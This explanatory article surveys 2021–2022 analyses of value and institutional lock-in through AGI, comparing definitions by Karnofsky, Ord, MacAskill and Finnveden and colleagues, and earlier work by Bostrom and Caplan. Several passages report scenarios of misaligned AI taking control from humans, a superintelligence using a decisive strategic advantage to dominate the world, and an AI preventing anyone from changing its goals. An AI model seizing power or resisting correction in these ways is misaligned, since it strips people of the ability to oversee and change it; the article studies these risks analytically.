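# Early analyses of value and institutional lock-in through AGI

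## Background to the lock-in debate

Rulers have often wanted their order to last forever, but none has kept one in place indefinitely. In 2021 and 2022, a small group of writers argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any task a person can do, might change this. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman made the fullest case in *AGI and lock-in* (2022). They argued that AGI would make it technologically feasible to preserve detailed values without loss, and to build institutions that would competently pursue those values for at least millions of years and plausibly for trillions. Such an outcome is usually called lock-in, which means that an important feature of the long-run future, such as who rules or which values the powerful hold, becomes settled after a time when it was open, though authors differ over the exact definition.

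Finnveden and colleagues cite two historical cases as signs that some authoritarian leaders wanted lasting control over the future. The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten stopped the worship of gods other than Aten, made some attempts to erase the other gods' names, and raised monuments, one of them called "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever". After his death, the old religion gradually returned and many of the monuments were taken down. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that Akhenaten might have prevented this reversal if he had had the means to enforce stability. Their other case is Nazi Germany, sometimes known as the "Thousand-Year Reich", which lasted twelve years. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, makes a similar remark about emperors and dictators in *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*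 (2021). He adds that elected governments, too, may at times have wanted to make some features of their societies permanent.

In their 2022 report, Finnveden and colleagues mostly argue that lock-in is feasible, and give only a few pages to whether anyone would want an institution stabilised in this way. They hold that people could stabilise many features of society in many different forms, so the long-term outcome depends on what happens early on. They contrast this view with four others. Humanity might be almost certain to go extinct within a million years. Darwinian pressure might push intelligent life towards maximal reproduction whatever anyone decides. Moral reflection might reliably lead everyone to the same higher goal. Or the choices of intelligent beings might always remain too unpredictable for anyone to foresee the next thousand years. Finnveden and colleagues think this last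 possibility is unlikely, but grant that one could reasonably argue for any of the other three.

### Basic terms

Finnveden and colleagues define AGI as existing once it is possible to build an AI system that performs all tasks at least as well, and at least as cheaply, as any particular human. The cost condition matters because an institution would still have reason to rely on people for any work that machines could do only at a higher price. They consider roughly human-level AI and leave aside superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), which they think is unimportant to their arguments. They do not claim that very stable institutions would become feasible immediately after AGI, since AI with the right stabilising characteristics might take longer to develop. They also do not treat full AGI as strictly necessary, since systems well below human level in some areas might be enough.

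Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. A 2022 paper described the problem as unsolved and said that humanity knew less about predicting and controlling advanced AI than about predicting and controlling people. It suggested that enough time and effort would probably produce an adequate solution, but left open whether this would happen. Without a solution, one possible result is a misaligned takeover, in which AI systems with unintended goals gain control from humans. A failure of alignment would therefore probably not return the world to politics as usual. According to the paper, humans could lose power permanently if people kept building more capable and more numerous systems without solving the problem.

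A whole brain emulation is a computer simulation of a particular human brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. Karnofsky prefers the broader term "digital people", which covers computer-based minds that are like humans and that an operator could copy, speed up, slow down or reset. His *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021) describes a simulation of the reader that responds to virtual hunger, virtual weather or a virtual inbox just as the reader would. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, he used the example of the American football player Jerry Rice, who looked a little more realistic in each year's edition of a video game. A digital person is what one would get if that process continued until the simulation was perfect.

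Karnofsky mainly has in mind simulations of human brains, but he would also count some minds quite unlike ours as digital people, if they could properly be considered descendants of humanity. He assumes that digital people would be conscious and would have human rights, and discusses such basic questions in a companion piece, the *Digital People FAQ*. Much of his picture comes from *Age of Em*, a 2016 book by the economist Robin Hanson about a society of brain emulations. Karnofsky finds the book too specific in many places and does not expect a real world of digital people to have much in common with Hanson's.

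An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the obvious case, but humanity could also survive and still lose that potential, for instance by locking in bad values.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is one of today's main moral priorities, because future people matter too and there could be vastly more of them than are alive now. Karnofsky became concerned with the far future through his work on global health. He told 80,000 Hours that he began by asking how to stop people dying of malaria when a five-dollar bed net could prevent it. He kept asking whether he could help even more, and ended up caring about people not yet born and about digital people. He granted that this reasoning involves many unsettled philosophical debates. The factual claim about lock-in does not depend on those debates, since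 someone could accept that an institution might last a million years and still deny that the distant future should weigh much in present decisions.

### Why the timescale matters

Regimes, ideologies and cultures have always come and gone. A reformer today can hope to influence the next few decades, perhaps the next few centuries, but has little reason to expect a predictable effect on anything much later. But if lock-in is possible, events in this century could, as Karnofsky puts it, affect life in predictable, systematic ways for an almost unimaginable length of time.

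How long lock-in could last depends on where the civilisation lives. Finnveden and colleagues cite predictions that the sun's evolution will kill off all complex life on Earth in one to two billion years, and that the sun will consume the planet in seven to eight billion. Their figure of millions of years is well within the time Earth will remain habitable. They are especially confident of this figure because a civilisation could last that long while giving up economic growth and new technology. Their figure of trillions of years requires leaving Earth, which would take considerable technological progress, and over so long a period a civilisation might encounter aliens or physical events that nobody can now foresee.

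Even an order that lasted one million years, the smaller figure, would last about two hundred times as long as recorded history, which covers about five thousand years.

Settling space would also raise the number of lives at stake. In his essay on digital people, Karnofsky argues that such minds could exist anywhere computers can run, and that the raw materials and energy for computers are abundant throughout the galaxy. The population could become enormous. For a longtermist, lock-in matters more the longer the order lasts and the more people live under it.

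Finnveden and colleagues write that important features of the future could become determined relatively soon, but they mean soon compared with trillions of years and do not forecast a date. Karnofsky ties the idea to this century.

### The Most Important Century series

Karnofsky published the eleven posts of his "most important century" series on his blog, Cold Takes, in 2021. He summarised their thesis in his roadmap to the series (2021). He saw a good chance that humans would develop technologies this century that lead to a state where "humans as we know them are no longer the main force in world events". He also saw a good chance that whatever became the main force, whether digital people, misaligned AI or something else, would create highly stable civilisations that populate the galaxy for billions of years. He thought it very unclear whether this would be good or bad.

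Karnofsky's series starts from the claim that the present is unusual. In its introduction to the interview, 80,000 Hours says that the world economy grew by less than 0.1% a year for the first 99% of human history and has grown by more than 2% a year since the industrial revolution. Karnofsky argues that growth could hardly continue at the current rate for more than about another 8,200 years. By then, growth of 2% a year would have multiplied the economy by roughly 10 to the power of 70, and the galaxy does not have enough atoms to support an economy of that size. Growth must therefore eventually slow, unless it speeds up or collapses first. In all of these cases, the last few centuries are a brief and exceptional period in history.

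*The "most important century" blog post series* (2021) explains why the far future might arrive early. On Karnofsky's account, economic growth was a feedback loop for most of history: more resources supported more people, who had more ideas, which produced more resources. A couple of centuries ago population growth levelled off, and extra resources began to make people richer instead of more numerous. AI could restore this loop. With AI that does all the work of advancing science and technology, which Karnofsky calls PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement), more resources would fund more AI systems, which would supply more ideas. Developments that one might expect to take 100,000 years could take ten years, or even one. This speed also makes misalignment more dangerous, because systems with the wrong objectives could do great harm very quickly.

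In 2021 Karnofsky forecast a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a qualitatively unfamiliar future. He relied mainly on the "biological anchors" method, which estimates when it will become affordable to train AI models using amounts of computation derived from human brains and from evolution.

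Karnofsky's essay on digital people discusses lock-in in a fairly short passage. He imagines a community of digital people whose government turns authoritarian and repeals their basic rights. Its leader then reprograms the virtual environment they all live in to reset to an earlier state if power changes hands. Someone outside could still destroy or hack the server, but after a long period of space settlement, it might be light-years from anyone who wanted to. Karnofsky found this disturbing, and noted that the same method could permanently protect certain human rights.

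He does not claim to have shown that any of this would work. In the follow-up on lock-in, he calls his main treatment "pretty hand-wavy" and notes that no in-depth technical report supported it. He also argues that most of the series would still hold if lock-in turned out to be impossible. Lock-in raises the stakes, but even without it, people in this century would have the final opportunity to influence how control of the world passes from humans to something quite unlike them, and that alone could make the century the most important one.

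### The texts and their authors

The main texts appeared within sixteen months. Karnofsky posted the roadmap on 30 June 2021. The physicist Jess Riedel put *Value lock-in notes* (Riedel 2021) on his own website on 25 July, and Karnofsky posted the essay on digital people on 27 July. In a follow-up dated 11 November, Karnofsky responded to a critique on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias. He referred readers to Riedel's notes for the technical case and to a forthcoming book by the philosopher William MacAskill for a longer discussion. That book, *What We Owe the Future*, came out in 2022 and discusses value lock-in in its fourth chapter. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman published their analysis in October 2022.

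These analyses all built on earlier work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the economist Bryan Caplan had already written about world government and lasting totalitarianism, and the 2022 report also lists discussions of value lock-in by Paul Christiano (2014), Hanson (2018) and Brian Tomasik (2020).

*AGI and Lock-in* began with parts of an unfinished report that Riedel had drafted while employed at Open Philanthropy, where he had also written informal notes on lock-in. Lukas Finnveden was the lead author and did most of his work in the Research Scholars Programme of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. He had moved to Open Philanthropy by the time of publication. Carl Shulman contributed many of the ideas, and both he and Riedel commented on several rounds of drafts. Finnveden and colleagues posted the work on the Effective Altruism Forum on 29 October 2022, so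 2022 is the correct year, although the copy on the website of Forethought, a research organisation, is dated 12 October 2023.

These authors were not independent of one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. Karnofsky relied on Riedel's notes, and Riedel's draft then fed into the report that supplied the detail Karnofsky's essays lacked. Shulman contributed to both the essays and the report. In his acknowledgements, Karnofsky claimed almost no originality and said that a huge amount of his thinking came from Shulman, Christiano and Dario Amodei. There was also no wider group of specialists to check the results against. Karnofsky wrote in the roadmap that his claims neither contradicted an expert consensus nor had the support of one, because no field of experts studied them.

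## What counts as lock-in

The early writers on lock-in relied on one another's work but defined the term differently. All of their definitions cover the case that worried them most, in which a ruler uses AI to entrench his own views permanently. The definitions differ on whether lock-in also includes human extinction, a society that has run out of new arguments, and a democracy that never ends.

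### Four definitions

Karnofsky uses "lock-in" for a situation in which key things about society, such as who is in power or which religions and ideologies dominate, stay fixed indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years. He calls the opposite "dynamism" or "instability", meaning that such things change within decades, centuries or millennia. His definition does not specify whether anyone in a locked-in society could still change these things.

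In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) sorts existential catastrophes by which aspects of the future "get locked in". The result could be a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a civilisation that survives in a terrible form with little or no value. Finnveden and colleagues quote a more general statement from the same book, that lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". This wording covers any key aspect of the future, good or bad, including whether there are people in it.

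MacAskill's definition in *What We Owe the Future* is narrower, because it concerns only values. As Persson and Savulescu quote him in *On the prospects of longtermism* (2024), value lock-in is an event that causes one value system, or a set of value systems, "to persist for an extremely long time". MacAskill compares history to molten glass, which is easy to shape until it cools. In his example, Chinese philosophical culture could have taken many forms during the Hundred Schools of Thought, a period of competing philosophies. By the time of the Song dynasty, ideological change was still possible but much more difficult.

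On this view, lock-in is a matter of degree. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *Value lock-in* (2022) defines it more strictly, requiring that the values that determine the long-term future of Earth-originating life "can no longer be altered". The Song dynasty would not meet that definition, since its culture could still change.

In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), the philosopher Eric Schliesser objects that MacAskill never offers a measure of how malleable a society is. Without one, it is hard to check MacAskill's claim that the present is an unusually open period, or to tell when lock-in has occurred.

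Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, takes value lock-in to mean a future point when the values that control actions stop changing, and argues that MacAskill mixes up two ways of getting there. An immortal power with stable values might take over the world and prevent any deviation. Or, with nobody in charge, competition might continue until the "fittest" values became the most common. Both outcomes satisfy MacAskill's definition because it doesn't specify a cause. Karnofsky calls it discretionary lock-in when governments can fix whatever features they choose, and puts a galaxy that military competition has filled with the most productive and aggressive beings in a separate category.

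### Lock-in as a prediction

Finnveden and colleagues begin by defining an institution, or some other feature of the world, as very stable if it has a very high probability of persisting for a very long time. They set no figure for "very high", but the standard is demanding on any reasonable reading. An institution with a constant annual risk of collapse would need that risk to be about one in ten million to have a 90% chance of lasting a million years.

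This definition needs an account of whose probability counts. If it were anyone's personal estimate, lock-in would happen whenever somebody believed that it had. A fully objective probability is, as Finnveden told the newsletter Future Matters, "a bit of a fraught concept". The 2022 report uses a compromise, "pseudo-objective" probability, which is the estimate of an imagined observer who knows far more than we do and has watched the histories of millions of civilisations similar to ours. This observer still treats effectively unpredictable processes, such as the weather or the exact DNA of people not yet born, as random. A feature is stable if this observer would confidently expect it to last.

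Imagining an informed observer separates two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose a government hands the enforcement of its constitution to AI systems, and nobody is sure whether the systems have the goals their designers intended. If they do, the constitution will almost certainly last a million years, and if they don't, it will soon collapse. Someone today might give it a 50% chance of lasting, but the informed observer would know how the systems worked and would put the chance close to either 0% or 100%. Suppose the survival of another constitution depends on the character of a future heir to the throne. Even the informed observer would put its chance of lasting at 50%. Both constitutions look equally secure today, but only the first might already be very stable. Finnveden and colleagues value this feature of their definition because it lets them say that an institution is "50% likely to be very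 stable".

They then define lock-in as a change in what the observer would predict. A feature becomes locked in at a particular time if two conditions hold:

- Before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run.
- After that time, the uncertainty is significantly smaller, and far fewer possibilities have a non-trivial probability.

A lock-in event can leave more than one possibility open. If ten ideologies could each have come to dominate the world, and a war leaves only two with any real chance, the war is a lock-in event under the definition, even though the winner is still unknown. Better forecasting alone doesn't lock anything in, because it changes our uncertainty but not that of the observer in the definition.

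The first condition requires that the future was once open, so it also excludes anything that was bound to happen. Finnveden dropped this condition when he summarised lock-in for Future Matters as "predictable stability", meaning that some property of the world will very probably hold for a very long time. That shorter version is the report's definition of stability, and it would include features that could never have turned out differently.

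Finnveden and colleagues separately define global value lock-in, the type that concerns them most. Before it happens, powerful actors might end up adopting any of many different values. Afterwards, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller subset, and it is very unlikely that any powerful actor in that civilisation will ever adopt values from outside it. The definition doesn't require a single ruler or ideology, and it doesn't depend on what people without power believe.

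Permanent global value lock-in would last until the civilisation ended. But Finnveden and colleagues also use the term for cases that end earlier, if they last at least millions of years and substantially affect the value of humanity's long-run future. Their example is a civilisation that keeps the same values for a billion years and then meets aliens.

### Being unable to change and not wanting to

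Finnveden and colleagues reject Ord's definition because it depends on whether someone is able to make a change. Applying it requires deciding which entities count and what options each has. They argue that this is often hard when the entities were created to dislike certain changes.

Suppose again that AI systems enforce a constitution, and that they want to preserve it, as their designers intended. They control the army and the computers, so they are physically able to repeal the constitution, but they never will. Whether this is lock-in depends on who counts as having the option to change the constitution. Changing it would be easy for the AI systems, so there is no lock-in if they count. It would be almost impossible for the human citizens, so there is lock-in if only they count. The constitution is equally likely to last under either definition. Finnveden told Future Matters that much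 of the report's story about how lock-in could happen involves AI systems with particular, stable preferences. He did not think it made sense, in that setting, to distinguish strongly between disliking a change and being unable to make it.

MacAskill later took a similar view in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*. He writes that lock-in is hard to define usefully, and that focusing on whether anyone could leave a state misses cases where powerful agents shape society in a certain way and keep choosing it. He proposes a broader term, "persistent path-dependence", for effects that could easily not have occurred, are expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifespan (assuming that this is long), and should change what we think about the value of civilisation even in the very distant future.

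The argument against Ord's definition is strong if the aim is to predict the future, but weaker if the aim is to judge it. People who cannot change their constitution are in a different position from people who keep theirs because they like it, even if both constitutions will last equally long. A purely predictive definition ignores this difference.

### Values and institutions

Value lock-in fixes the values that all powerful actors hold, while institutional lock-in fixes who rules, or the rules and procedures a society uses to make decisions. Finnveden and colleagues list several goals of both kinds that an AI-based institution might preserve. They include a value, such as reverence for a particular religion, and a procedure, such as a requirement that future decisions be made democratically. Another is always to do what a particular group of people would have wanted, which gives that group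 lasting authority even if its members are long dead.

Either kind of lock-in could occur without the other. Dynasties and constitutions could change while every government enforced the same religion, which would be value lock-in without institutional lock-in. Or a parliament could survive for a million years while its members' moral views changed completely.

Schliesser thinks that MacAskill pays too little attention to institutions. On Schliesser's reading, MacAskill mentions institutional design but doesn't use it in his argument, and treats technology as the cause of value lock-in. Schliesser points out that the Hundred Schools of Thought flourished during the Warring States period, when no empire controlled China, and argues that the absence of empire is good for pluralism. He concludes that anyone who fears rigid values should study the institutions that prevent empire and sustain diversity.

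MacAskill connects the two kinds of lock-in in his "lock-in paradox", the idea that people need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Persson and Savulescu take this to mean locking in the value of tolerance, which they consider dangerous because a tolerant society may let intolerant movements grow until they win. Their reading also suggests that the two kinds of lock-in are hard to separate in practice. A procedure lasts only if someone with enough power keeps wanting to uphold it. In the report's scenarios, AI systems would uphold the procedure, so even a purely institutional lock-in would need enforcers with fixed values, at least about the procedure itself.

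### Stability with exceptions

An institution can also be stable against some sources of change and open to others. In the simplest example from Finnveden and colleagues, an institution's values can change only through the decisions of certain people. They suggest that it could plausibly be good to build institutions open to only a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection.

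If a ban on some weapon were fully stable, no vote, argument or discovery would ever lift it. If the ban were stable against everything except votes, an electorate could lift it, but a coup or a drift in the enforcers' goals could not. The two bans might need much of the same machinery, because both require something to stop every unauthorised change.

The exceptions also affect how long a feature can be expected to last. If voters are likely to repeal the ban within a century, the ban is not stable, although the voters' control over it may be stable. So a claim that an institution is stable needs to specify both the feature and which sources of change remain open.

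### Five cases compared

Finnveden and colleagues name extinction and uncoordinated space colonisation as examples of lock-in. They discuss the rash decree and the reflective society together. The other verdicts in the table follow from the wording of each definition.

| Case | Karnofsky | Ord | MacAskill (values only) | Finnveden and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | No, since no society remains | Yes | No, since no values persist | Yes |
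| Independent colonisation waves that make coordination impossible | Not by itself | Yes, if this is a key aspect of the future | Not by itself | Yes |
| A dictator's rash decree, enforced by AI | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it fixes values | Yes |
| A society that has reflected for centuries and is unlikely to change its mind | Yes, if its ideology stays fixed | No, since it could still change | Yes | Yes |
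| A permanent democracy whose policies vary | Unclear | Depends on whether voters could abolish it | No, if voters' values keep changing | Yes for the democracy, no for its policies |

Extinction counts as lock-in under the two definitions that apply to any important feature of the future, but not under the two that concern rulers or values, because nobody is left to rule or to value anything. If misaligned AI replaced humanity and then kept its own goals for a billion years, Karnofsky's and MacAskill's definitions could apply to the AI's civilisation. Under the report's definition, extinction would not be a lock-in event if humanity had been almost certain to die out all along, because it would remove almost no uncertainty.

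In the colonisation case, many independent groups send settlers in different directions until global coordination becomes permanently infeasible. This rules out a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. Values and rulers might keep changing within every settlement, so Finnveden and colleagues count this as lock-in but not as global value lock-in. Values that nobody chose might still become locked in later if the settlements competed and, as Hanson describes, competition selected the same values everywhere.

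Whether the permanent democracy counts as lock-in depends on which feature one considers, since its elections are locked in but its policies are not. Karnofsky's definition gives no clear answer, because the people in power change at every election while the system for choosing them stays the same. He also describes an alternative to lock-in, a future of "true dynamism" in which specific measures are designed to protect diversity and unpredictability. A democracy with permanent protections against takeover might fit that description, although under the report's definition the protections would themselves be locked in. For Ord, the answer depends on the voters' powers. If they could vote to end democracy but never wanted to, democracy would not be almost impossible to change.

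All four definitions count the dictator's decree as lock-in, at least if it fixes values, but most also count the reflective society. Finnveden and colleagues list this as a downside of their own definition. It does not distinguish a rash decision to lock in one person's current best guess about how society should look from a thoughtful society that is open to changing its mind but unlikely to, because it has already reflected so much. Finnveden described the second case to Future Matters as a very democratic society of open-minded people who have already worked through every argument they could think of, which counts as lock-in because its future has become predictable. He concluded that the definition was "very much not up to the task of separating good futures from bad ones", and that future work should use finer categories of stability and governance.

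Ord's definition does separate the two cases, since the people living under the decree cannot change it and the members of the reflective society can. Stability with exceptions can also separate them, without a full account of who is able to do what. If someone discovered a powerful new argument against the prevailing values, the reflective society would consider it and might change course, while the AI systems enforcing the decree would ignore or suppress it. The decree is therefore stable even when new arguments appear, whereas the society is stable only because it is unlikely to meet an argument it has not already considered. This approach requires choosing which hypothetical events matter.

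Many real cases could fall between these two. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution could become stable gradually. A group might begin by making society secure for a few decades, then reflect on its values for hundreds of years and slowly become more confident in them, with no sharp point at which value lock-in happened. All of humanity could take part in such a process, but a small group that held all the power could also carry it out alone, and everyone else would then have no say in the resulting values.

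## World government and lasting totalitarianism before 2021

Analyses from 2021 and 2022 combined two older ideas, that a single power might come to control the whole world and that an oppressive regime might never end. Bostrom worked on the first from 2002 and saw AI as one way it could happen. In 2008, Caplan made a detailed case for the second that hardly involves AI.

### Bostrom's list of existential risks

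*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) listed risks that could permanently destroy humanity's potential. An oppressive world government would belong on the list only if it never ended. Bostrom called a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade extremely horrible but "endurable", since humanity could eventually recover.

He divided these risks into four groups. A "bang" is a sudden extinction. In a "crunch", humanity survives but never develops into what he called posthumanity, a far more technologically advanced form of life. In a "shriek", humanity reaches that stage, but only in a very narrow and mostly undesirable form. A "whimper" is a slow decline in which a posthuman civilisation loses the things we value.

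World governments appear in two of these groups. Bostrom's example of a crunch is a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement that comes to dominate the world and stops technological progress. The halt would be permanent only if the government could prevent insurrections, for example through advanced surveillance or mind control. He thought crunches much less likely than bangs and did not want them to play a dominant role in people's thinking.

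He took the shrieks more seriously. One of them is a "repressive totalitarian global regime", an intolerant world government that acts on mistaken religious or ethical convictions and allows only a small part of the good that a posthuman world could contain. A small group might create such a government if it could choose the goals of the first superintelligence. If that system appeared suddenly and could take over the world, the future might reflect only the "idiosyncratic values" of its owners or designers. This entry is the closest to the later idea of lock-in, because people would use the power of AI to impose their own values.

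Another shriek is a takeover by an "upload", which is Bostrom's word for a whole brain emulation. An upload's intelligence would be easier to enhance than a biological person's, because someone could run it faster, give it more computing power or streamline its design. Beyond a certain point, it might work out how to improve itself, and each improved version would be better at designing the next. If this happened suddenly, one upload could become superhuman while everyone else remained at roughly the human level. It could then invent new technologies and stop anyone else from uploading. The ruler in this scenario is a former human, so the scenario is not clearly human rule or AI rule. Bostrom listed a superintelligence with badly programmed goals separately.

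He thought the shrieks had substantial probability but gave no separate figure for them. He considered it misguided to put the total risk of existential disaster below 25%.

The 2002 paper mostly assumes that these regimes would last. Bostrom makes stability part of the repressive regime scenario but doesn't explain why the rulers or their successors would never change course. The technologies he mentions for the crunch would stop rebels but wouldn't keep a ruler from having a change of heart. Elsewhere, he recommends developing surveillance vigorously, along with other technologies that could reduce a wide range of risks. The paper therefore presents surveillance both as protection against catastrophe and as a way to make a bad government permanent.

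### The singleton

Bostrom's 2002 paper also presented a singleton as a possible remedy. An appendix describes how a civilisation might evolve into something worthless. Uploads and other machine minds could copy themselves almost instantly, so evolution among them would be very fast. The activities we value might not be the most productive, and anyone who spent resources on unproductive "hobbies" might lose out to competitors who spent none. A society could tax the competitors to protect the hobbyists, but it would then fall behind societies that didn't. Bostrom concluded that the only way to avoid this might be a single independent agent at the highest level of organisation.

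*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005), a short note published in a journal in 2006, defined the concept more fully. The single agency at the top must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and to control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or aliens were within reach. But several singletons could exist in the universe if they were too far apart to affect one another.

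Bostrom's definition of a singleton is much broader than world government. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic and a sufficiently powerful superintelligent machine would all count. A singleton might also form with nobody in charge. If every advanced culture came to accept the same basic values, the cultures together would be an "agency" in his broad sense. A moral code could also create a singleton if it required its followers to favor one another. Once enough people followed the code and could check who else did, joining would be in everyone else's interest.

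All singletons can solve global coordination problems, and Bostrom thought this was the main reason to want a good one. It could prevent arms races, which are costly even if they don't end in war. It could prevent a race to colonise space, which Hanson's modelling suggested would use up shared resources. It could also change evolutionary pressures so that they didn't lead to a terrible outcome.

The remaining benefit Bostrom saw in a singleton, or single world power, is that creating one could prevent someone worse from creating it first. The danger later writers feared most was that a state, an elite group or an individual might gain a decisive technological advantage, such as superintelligence, and use it to harm everyone else or seize enormous resources. Bostrom noted that the winner might then form a singleton, whereas one created beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly.

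The main danger of a singleton is that it might turn out bad, and a whole civilisation would then go bad with it. A singleton could also bring extra bureaucracy, and a group that tried to create one by force might start a war with other powers.

Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form. Human organisation had grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, with international bodies now added, and he expected the trend to continue. Better surveillance and AI might make a singleton more likely. Cryptography might make one less likely, at least if it depended on strong central control.

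He was more cautious about whether a singleton would last. It "might be perpetually stable", he wrote, if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies allowed it to prevent internal challenges. This short argument for permanence covers only some of the ways a singleton could change. A singleton has the power to defeat its enemies by definition, but the definition doesn't imply that its goals will stay the same. A world republic could elect a new government every five years and remain a singleton throughout. A dictator's heir could abandon the dictator's ideology without anyone challenging the regime.

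### A decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom examined how AI could produce a singleton. The key concept is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead over everyone else large enough to allow complete world domination. According to a chapter summary on the blog Productivity Readers (2020), a system that reached strong superintelligence months before its rivals would have such an advantage and might have enough time to deal with them and establish a singleton.

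Whether a few months are enough depends on how quickly the leading system improves. Suppose one project is six months ahead of the next. If progress from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence takes ten years, the second project will never be far behind. If it takes a week, the first project will have a superintelligence for almost six months while its rival has nothing comparable.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom mainly feared rule by the AI itself. The book suggests that this rule might last because an AI with a goal has a reason to stop anyone from changing it. If the goal changed, the AI would no longer pursue the original one. This addresses the possibility, ignored in the 2002 paper, that a ruler's values might change, but only if the AI's goals are stable in the first place. It doesn't show that human rulers with a decisive advantage would keep their own values, unless they handed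 control to an AI that preserved them.

### Caplan on why totalitarian regimes ended

In *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Caplan asked whether past totalitarian regimes were short-lived for inherent or accidental reasons. He used "totalitarian" to mean something more extreme than dictatorial. According to the abstract, these governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, and only a small fraction of their brutality was necessary to stay in power. The main purpose of the brutality was to turn ordinary, selfish people into willing servants of their rulers.

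Caplan argued that these regimes could have lasted much longer. Nazi Germany fell only because it lost a war, and Hitler faced no serious internal opposition once he was dictator. His generals favoured a less aggressive foreign policy, so pressure from below did not force him into the war. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. He also denied that the Soviet and Maoist systems ended because they didn't work, since Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people to death, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good.

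In Caplan's view, totalitarianism ended in the Soviet Union and China because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain it. Khrushchev kept the basic structure of Stalin's system but killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. Decades later, few reliable veterans of the Stalin years were left, and in 1985 the party appointed Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms escalated until the Soviet Union broke up. In China, Deng Xiaoping took over after a brief power struggle and moved the country towards a market economy. The old leaders could have tried harder to prevent these changes. The Politburo could have considered only hardliners, and Mao could have had Deng killed.

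Caplan thought the successors probably moderated their policies mainly because freer countries existed. People in those countries were visibly richer and happier, and senior party members were especially likely to see this for themselves. A regime could cut off contact, as North Korea and communist Albania did, and this would probably help it survive for a few generations. But totalitarian states are bad at innovation, so without foreign ideas such a regime would fall further behind until its neighbours could remove it at little risk.

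Caplan argued that a global totalitarian state would escape this dilemma, because it could stagnate without falling behind anyone and its elites would have no direct evidence that a better way of life was possible. Stagnation might even help, since officials would find it easier to avoid all change than to work out which changes were dangerous. A world divided between a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's *1984*, would be nearly as stable. The main risk would be a state splitting up, because having more countries would increase the chance that one became free and made the others look bad.

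Caplan argues for permanence, whereas Bostrom only assumed it in his 2002 list, but Caplan's argument depends on very few cases. He acknowledged this and said that the collapse of the Soviet bloc basically counted as one data point. He also infers from the order of events why the successors lost faith, and doesn't show what Khrushchev or Deng thought about life abroad. The argument applies less well to ordinary authoritarian regimes, which Caplan considered quite durable already. Many of them are reasonably prosperous, so they can let their people see the outside world without much risk.

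### Technologies that could solve succession

Bostrom had emphasised surveillance, but Caplan thought it was unlikely to make totalitarian rule last longer. He argued that after Stalin, the Soviet regime could keep the country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The threat to the regime came from secret sceptics within the party, and cameras in people's homes would have done little to expose them.

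He considered other technologies more dangerous. Brain scans might reveal what party members really believed, and psychiatric drugs might make people docile without making them much less productive. A regime could use genetic tests to keep people with a predisposition to critical thinking out of the party. A more ambitious regime could control reproduction entirely and breed loyal citizens. Fairly soon, a sceptic would have very little chance of rising to the top.

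Life extension would make succession rare or eliminate it. Caplan thought it reasonable to believe that Stalin and Mao would still be in power if medicine could have kept them in peak condition forever. This assumes that they would not have changed their minds over the centuries and that no rival would have removed them.

He recognised that technology could also weaken such regimes. Fax machines and photocopiers had helped people behind the Iron Curtain learn about the outside world and organise resistance, and genetic screening might prevent the birth of a future Stalin instead of a future dissident. He still expected technology to eventually provide everything stable totalitarianism needed. But he did not want to ban it, since it would be "madness" to make everyone die of old age to avoid a small risk of tyranny in the distant future. He advised giving individuals freedom to use the new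 technologies and watching governments' use of them very closely.

AI is not on his list of dangerous technologies. The rulers he feared were human, and they would need human officials and successors who remained loyal.

### World government and Caplan's 5%

Caplan's greatest political worry was a move towards world government. He thought this might happen peacefully. The European Union had brought countries about halfway to regional government without conquest, other regions might copy it, and the resulting blocs might eventually merge. Environmental treaties might also lead to a world agency whose powers gradually extended to much of domestic policy.

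Caplan was especially worried that people might create a world government to prevent some other catastrophe. He accepted that a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity really were doomed without drastic action, but he thought that people often exaggerate such dangers and that unification might be a greater threat than the problems it was supposed to solve. This was an unusual message for a book about global catastrophes. He repeated it when he publicised the chapter on Econlib (2008), writing that a world totalitarian order was probably more likely than most people thought.

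He put the probability at 5% that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He admitted that the number involved guesswork, but thought that a number would make it easier to see where people disagreed. He also gave estimates for particular conditions:

| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| No condition | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with reproductive freedom | 3% |
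| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall in the next thousand years | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

The number of countries affects the risk far more than genetic screening does. The risk is 250 times as high with one country as it is if the number of countries never falls.

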